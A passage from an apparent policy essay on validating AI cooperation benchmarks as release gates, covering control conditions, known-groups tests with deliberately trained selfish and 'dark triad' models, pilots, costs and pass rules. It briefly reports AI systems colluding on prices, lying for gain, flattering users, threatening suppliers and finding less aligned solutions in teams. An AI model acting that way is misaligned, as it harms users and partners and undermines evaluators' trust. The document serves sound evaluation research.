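The industry already tests models in a similar order. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how companies often start by comparing a new model with older ones on benchmarks. If the results are inconclusive, they test for specific skills an attacker would need, and they may then simulate much of an attack.

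### Eight steps and when to stop

The table lists the validation steps for a cooperation benchmark in order. The last column shows the most demanding role, out of the four, that the evidence would justify once the benchmark has passed that step and all earlier ones.

| Step | Stop if | Highest role justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the harm claim | Two people reading the same transcript can't agree on whether the harm occurred | Research measure |
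| 2. Run control conditions | An agent that lacks the quality under test reaches the pass mark | Research measure |
| 3. Test known groups | Models trained to be spiteful and models trained to be fair don't score apart | Research measure |
| 4. Audit the wording | The two groups' scores overlap under any equivalent wording | Result in a system card |
| 5. Measure repeatability | Repeated tests of a clearly good or clearly bad model often give different verdicts | Trigger for closer investigation |
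| 6. Have another team replicate the results | The two teams' results differ by more than they agreed to accept | Trigger for closer investigation |
| 7. Register predictions about pilot deployments | The score predicts conduct no better than general ability does | Trigger for closer investigation |
| 8. Report verdicts without consequences | Models that pass cause the named harm more often than the evaluators claimed | Condition of release |

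Evaluators who stop can repair the suite and should then return to the earliest step the repair affects. If they write new scenarios, for example, they have to run the control conditions on them.

Writing the harm claim takes almost no work, but a flawed claim can make the whole suite fail. Taylor warns that punitiveness must be distinguished from useful behaviour such as deterrence, so a claim about "excessive punishment" has to state how much punishment would be enough. If the claim omits that amount, no later step can fix it.

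In the wording audit, an effect that appears in only one model still counts against that model. But the suite has failed if rewording makes the spiteful and fair models indistinguishable.

### Control conditions

A control condition replaces the model under test, or part of the game, to check whether a good score requires the quality the suite is meant to measure.

One control must remove all communication, including shared drafts. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried to remove communication from the six-party game, but their agents took turns revising a deal to suit themselves before passing it on. García and colleagues point out that this is still a form of interaction.

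Another control is an agent that plays at random. It shows how much of the score comes from chance. Occasionally it outscores agents that are trying to do the task, as in Melting Pot's cooking scenario.

Fixed strategies take even less compute to test than language models, because they are short programs. In GovSim's fishery, for example, a program could always take a tenth of the fish in the lake. Five copies would survive all twelve months and catch the maximum of 120 tons each, although the program has no information about its partners. If one of the five took 20 tons every month instead, the lake would be empty in the fourth month. Evaluators who want to learn how a model treats its partners should therefore put more weight on games that such a program fails.

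They also have to decide in advance how to count unfinished games. García and colleagues seem to have used two methods in the same table. Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish one of its ten games, and its 44% success rate matches four successes in the nine it finished. Qwen 2.5 1.5B failed to finish six, but its 30% rate only makes sense as three successes in all ten. Counted the same way as Llama, Qwen would have scored 75%, close to GPT-4o Mini's 80%. A gate with a 70% pass mark would then have cleared Qwen, even though it failed to finish most of its games.

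### Known-groups tests

A known-groups test extends the earlier check on models with trained faults by adding models trained to have the opposite disposition. A suite that can't distinguish a model trained to be spiteful from one trained to be fair is unlikely to detect a subtler difference in a launch candidate.

#### Selfish and moral versions of GPT-4o

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The selfish version learned to maximise its own payoff. The moral version learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if its opponent behaved as it did.

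| Choice | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates as second player after the first has cooperated | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in a trust game | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split in the ultimatum game | 100% | 100% |

A suite that recorded only opening moves would have found the two versions almost identical. The measure matters as much as the game.

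The selfish version's opening moves also show that models don't always acquire the disposition they were trained to have. It opened by cooperating, when it should have defected given what it expected of its partner. Lu and colleagues suspect that it learned to cooperate first because so many of its training examples rewarded that. They also tried telling GPT-4o to be selfish or moral, but it cooperated a lot either way, so prompting is not an easy substitute for training.

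The training carried over to a different task, in which competing agents repeatedly set prices. When the prompt nudged them towards collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged the most, close to a monopoly price. The selfish version charged less and the moral version least, though still above the fully competitive price. Ordinary GPT-4o had cooperated very readily in the games, so here too a high cooperation score would have been a poor guide to collusion.

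#### Models with dark traits

A selfish model isn't necessarily spiteful. The published models closest to spiteful ones come from Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026). *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* trained models to answer personality questionnaires as a narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian (manipulative) person would, and trained "light" counterparts to give the opposite answers. There were eight versions of each of seven base models, 56 in total. Some training sets had as few as 36 items.

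The dark versions endorsed a harmful action in 44.3% of dilemmas where it was wrong by two different moral standards, compared with 22.3% for the untrained models. When they could gain by lying to someone at that person's expense, they lied in about 48% of cases, compared with 34%.

However, all the dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic. Training a model to be spiteful could similarly make it nasty in general. Lulla and colleagues also tested only single replies, not interactive games, so nobody knows how these models would treat a partner over ten rounds.

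Nobody appears to have trained a model to be spiteful and then tested it on a cooperation benchmark. None of the publications listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) seems to describe such a model, though the charity plans to focus on malevolent personas. For now, a company that wants to run this test would have to train its own spiteful model.

#### Checking that the trained models are suitable

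Evaluators should first confirm that the spiteful models really are spiteful, using a task outside the suite. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) contains one that needs only a small change. Two players start with 100 points, and each decides whether to give the other 50, which the game doubles. After the model gives and its partner doesn't, the model can spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner.

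A fair model might pay to punish the partner, so evaluators should add a version in which the partner is equally generous, like the spite item proposed earlier. Only the spiteful model should pay in both versions.

A model may also get a bad result because it is confused. In a game where players contribute to a shared pot, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players who had contributed most. They did so even in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so they weren't retaliating. A larger model in the same experiment mostly punished low contributors. Evaluators should therefore also run a few weak, untrained models through the suite to check whether confused play gets scored as spite.

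Training can also damage a model, and a suite might detect the damage instead of the disposition. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that an earlier model, trained on insecure computer code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. Newer models trained on text gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time. But *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that existing models of this kind still behave unnaturally, and calls for more natural ones. The copies trained on harmless habits, suggested earlier, help with this problem because they should score like the fair models.

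A meaningless score would, by chance, rank every spiteful model below every fair one once in 20 tries with three models of each kind, but only once in 252 with five. Five of each is therefore a sensible minimum, preferably built on several base models. The pass mark should also fall between the two groups, since otherwise a suite could rank the models correctly and still pass them all.

### From the test to a pilot

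For the seventh step, evaluators need agents doing real work where somebody can stop them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible setup in which six agents had email accounts, permanent file storage and unrestricted command-line access for two weeks. Twenty researchers interacted with them, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses. The study recorded ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. It didn't test a cooperation score, but a company could use the same setup to test one, registering its predictions before the first day.

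The pilot has to be large enough to show whether the predictions are wrong. In the earlier example, two models break 12% and 4% of their promises when doing so is profitable. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference, the pilot would need about 180 agreements per model that are profitable to break. Evaluators should also count attempts to break promises even when a supervisor blocked them, because otherwise good supervision would make a bad model look safe.

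Predicted rates shouldn't come from tests that deliberately searched for failures. Anthropic gives this warning about its own audits, which searched for interesting failures and often tailored scenario details to particular models. How often a behaviour appears in such an audit depends partly on how well the search suited that model.

The final step is a dry run of the gate, in which the company applies the full pass rule to each new model and publishes the verdict, but the verdict doesn't affect the release. Bad scores still lead to investigations, as they have since the fifth step. The length of the dry run should be set in models rather than months. About 29 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between score and conduct, so one company would probably need to pool its results with others.

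### What a full test costs

A thorough test might run every combination of 10 scenarios, 6 wordings and 4 mixes of partners 59 times, for a total of 14,160 episodes. Fifty-nine runs without a failure would keep the upper limit on the failure rate below 5%. If each episode were the size of a GovSim game, with five agents fishing for twelve months, the agents would make about 850,000 decisions about how much to catch, not counting what they wrote in discussions. At $30 per game, the test would cost $424,800 for each model.

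Most of that money would buy very little information. The table shows how much each design reveals about the model's average behaviour in new scenarios. It keeps the earlier assumption that runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, and extends this to runs with different wordings and partners.

| Design | Episodes | Cost of runs | Worth this many independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 14,160 | $424,800 | 33 |
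| Half the scenarios | 7,080 | $212,400 | 17 |
| 5 runs of each combination | 1,200 | $36,000 | 33 |
| 1 run of each combination | 240 | $7,200 | 30 |
| 40 scenarios, 1 run of each combination | 960 | $28,800 | 122 |

Evaluators should cut repeated runs first. Going from 59 runs to five saves more than 90% of the cost and loses almost no information about the average. They could then spend some of the savings on new scenarios, since 30 more would add only $9,000 even at $300 each to write and check.

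Cutting the number of wordings or partner mixes is riskier because it can hide the conditions in which a model fails, even though it would hardly change the last column. In the earlier example, a model failed with two of six wordings. Evaluators who picked only two wordings at random would have had a 40% chance of missing both failing wordings. Testing each wording with only one partner mix is also risky, because a layout that has no effect in self-play can have a large effect with other partners.

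The smaller designs are worse at finding failures in a single combination, which was the purpose of the 59 runs. A compromise is to run each of the 240 combinations three times, then run the ten worst another 59 times, for a total of 1,310 episodes. Evaluators should judge those ten on the new runs alone, because some of them will have looked bad by chance. Three runs have an 88% chance of showing at least one failure in a combination that fails half the time, but only a 49% chance in one that fails a fifth of the time. If a failure that common could injure someone, the company should pay for more runs.

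### Set the pass rule by the cost of each error

Suppose 10 of the 100 models tested are harmful. The test catches 80% of the harmful models and wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Fails the test | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful models | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless models | 9 | 81 |

The test fails 17 models, nine of them harmless, and passes 83, two of them harmful. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10% to 2.4%, while a fail raises it to 47%. A fail is good evidence for starting an investigation but rather weak evidence for keeping a model off the market.

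The result depends heavily on how common harmful models are. If only one model in 100 were harmful, the same test would fail about 11 of the 100, and more than nine in ten of those would be harmless. Nobody knows the proportion of harmful models for any of the harms discussed here, which is another reason for the dry run.

A company can move the pass mark to get fewer false passes but more false alarms, or the reverse. The table adds a lenient and a strict version of the test. It shows the weighted total of errors for each version, counting a false alarm as 1 and a false pass as 1, 10 or 50.

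| Rule | False passes | False alarms | Total if a false pass costs 1 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Lenient | 4 | 3 | **7** | 43 | 203 |
| Middle | 2 | 9 | 11 | **29** | 109 |
| Strict | 1 | 27 | 28 | 37 | **77** |
| Hold everything back | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The lenient rule is best if a false pass does less harm than three false alarms, the middle rule if it does as much harm as three to 18, and the strict rule if it does as much as 18 to 63. If a false pass does more harm than 63 false alarms, even the strict rule isn't good enough to clear a model, and the company should add safeguards to every model or find better evidence.

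The same reasoning gives a rule for a single model. Holding it back is worthwhile if its chance of being harmful is greater than

1 / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false alarm. If *r* is 10, the threshold is 9%. If *r* is 50, the threshold is 2%, so a model that had passed the middle test, with its 2.4% chance of being harmful, would still be too risky.

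The harm a false alarm does depends on what the company does after a bad score. If the company only spends a week investigating, a false alarm does little harm and the pass mark should be strict. The same mark may be too strict if a bad score delays a product by three months. A company that changes how it uses the test therefore has to set the pass mark again.

### Retests can undo the pass rule

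A developer whose model fails will want to try again. If the errors come from chance, a harmful model has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, so its chance of passing at least once rises with every retry. The table uses the same 100 models.

| Retest policy | Harmful models cleared | Harmless models failed |
|---|---|---|
| One test, no retest | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Release after one pass in up to two attempts | 3.6 | 0.9 |
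| Release after one pass in up to three attempts | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| A model that fails must pass two new tests | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Every model must pass two tests | 0.4 | 17.1 |

Giving a failed model a second attempt almost eliminates false alarms but raises false passes by 80%. Requiring it to pass two new tests is much better, because this prevents most false alarms and lets through only a few more harmful models than allowing no retest.

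These figures assume that each attempt is independent. If the test has a blind spot, a harmful model that passes once will probably pass every time, and requiring two passes won't help much.

The developer may also change the model between attempts, which is the right response to a real fault. The retest should then use scenarios the developer hasn't seen, because a pass on the old ones may only show that the model has learned them. The company should limit the number of attempts in advance and publish how many it used. Otherwise, a developer could test ten slightly different versions and release whichever one passed by chance.

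### Should a company adopt a suite early?

The eight steps could take years, and some people will reasonably want to use a cooperation benchmark before they are finished.

The best argument for asking developers for results before the benchmarks are validated is that the missing evidence won't appear on its own. Developers mostly build what somebody asks for, and no framework currently calls for tests of cooperation or conflict. Without published scores for dozens of models, nobody can check whether the scores predict anything, so validation might never happen if it has to come first.

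Delay is also harmful if the danger already exists. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that the danger already exists. A company that tests agents only one at a time could miss such problems in every model it releases during the delay.

Part of the benefit of an imperfect gate comes simply from blocking models, which doesn't require a test. If a false pass is as bad as 50 false alarms, releasing every model is as bad as 500 false alarms. A test that catches half the harmful models and wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones reduces that total to 259, but blocking one model in ten at random would also reduce it, to 459. The rest of the test's benefit depends on it catching half the harmful models, and before the known-groups test and the pilots,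 nobody knows whether it does.

Early adoption could also make the test worse, because developers have a reason to train for a score once it affects launches. If that training cut the share of harmful models caught from 80% to 40%, the test in the main example would clear six harmful models instead of two, even as published scores improved.

People may also become less careful after a good result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, neither the company's offline evaluations nor its trials with users had caught the problem. Those tests were much closer to real use than a fishing game is. A company that skipped other checks because of a good cooperation score could be worse off than one with no score.

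Finally, a gate that is often wrong may damage trust in other gates, including better ones for biological and cyber risks. Safety benchmarks already have a mixed record. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and documented common failures and limitations. If a cooperation test delayed a popular model and the developer then showed that a bullet list had caused the failure, other developers would have an easy excuse to ignore the next bad result.

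The arguments for moving early mostly support collecting and publishing results, which doesn't require a pass mark. The objections apply mostly to pass marks, though a published ranking can also tempt developers to train for the score. A company should therefore run promising suites on every major model now, share the results with researchers, and add the score to its system card after the fourth step. The card should also give the controls' scores, so that readers can see whether a one-line program did as well as the model.

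Ye and colleagues similarly think that simulations used for exploratory work need only modest checks, while those used for policy advice need the strictest. But they think even an exploratory result should not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.

A specific event in a transcript can also justify an early investigation. If an agent threatens a supplier, staff should look into it even if no one has validated the scoring system.

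### Who should run the tests

The people who want to launch a model shouldn't decide whether it passes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating assessment teams from development teams for greater objectivity, and making clear who is responsible for acting on the results. This arrangement is enough for the first five steps, which need extensive model access and many small repairs. People who know the relevant trade, such as experienced buyers, should help write the harm claim.

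From the sixth step on, the work needs outsiders. A university or a government institute could replicate the results and hold the registered predictions and secret scenarios. Another AI company could also do this, and Anthropic has already tested another developer's models for harmful propensities. Competitors have the necessary skills and computers, but they may gain from a bad result, so they are better suited to finding problems than to deciding whether a model can launch.

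### When to withdraw a suite

Benchmarks usually lose their value when every new model gets a top score. The Frontier Model Forum says developers typically respond by creating harder versions or new tasks. When a benchmark measures a propensity, however, a long run of good scores might just mean that the models behave well. Evaluators can check whether the suite still works by retesting the spiteful models and testing new ones built on the latest base models. It should keep influencing releases only if these models still fail.

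A suite should also lose its role if developers have obtained the secret scenarios, if an audit finds faults that would have changed past verdicts, or if the products it represents have changed too much. For example, a test of agents that exchange text messages may reveal little about agents that share a memory.

*BenchRisk* can help with regular inspections. The paper that introduced it, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 ways to reduce the risk.

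One harmful model passing isn't enough reason to withdraw the test, because the pass rule already allows for some. In the main example, 2.4% of the models that pass are harmful. But if three of the first 20 to pass turned out to be harmful, the claimed error rates would almost certainly be wrong, since that would happen only about 1% of the time if they were correct.

Someone outside the development team should decide whether to withdraw a suite, because a developer whose model has just failed has a reason to find fault with the test. If the fault is real, the model still hasn't passed, so senior reviewers should consider the other evidence and decide whether to release it. They should also review models already on the market that the company released mainly because they scored well on the withdrawn suite.
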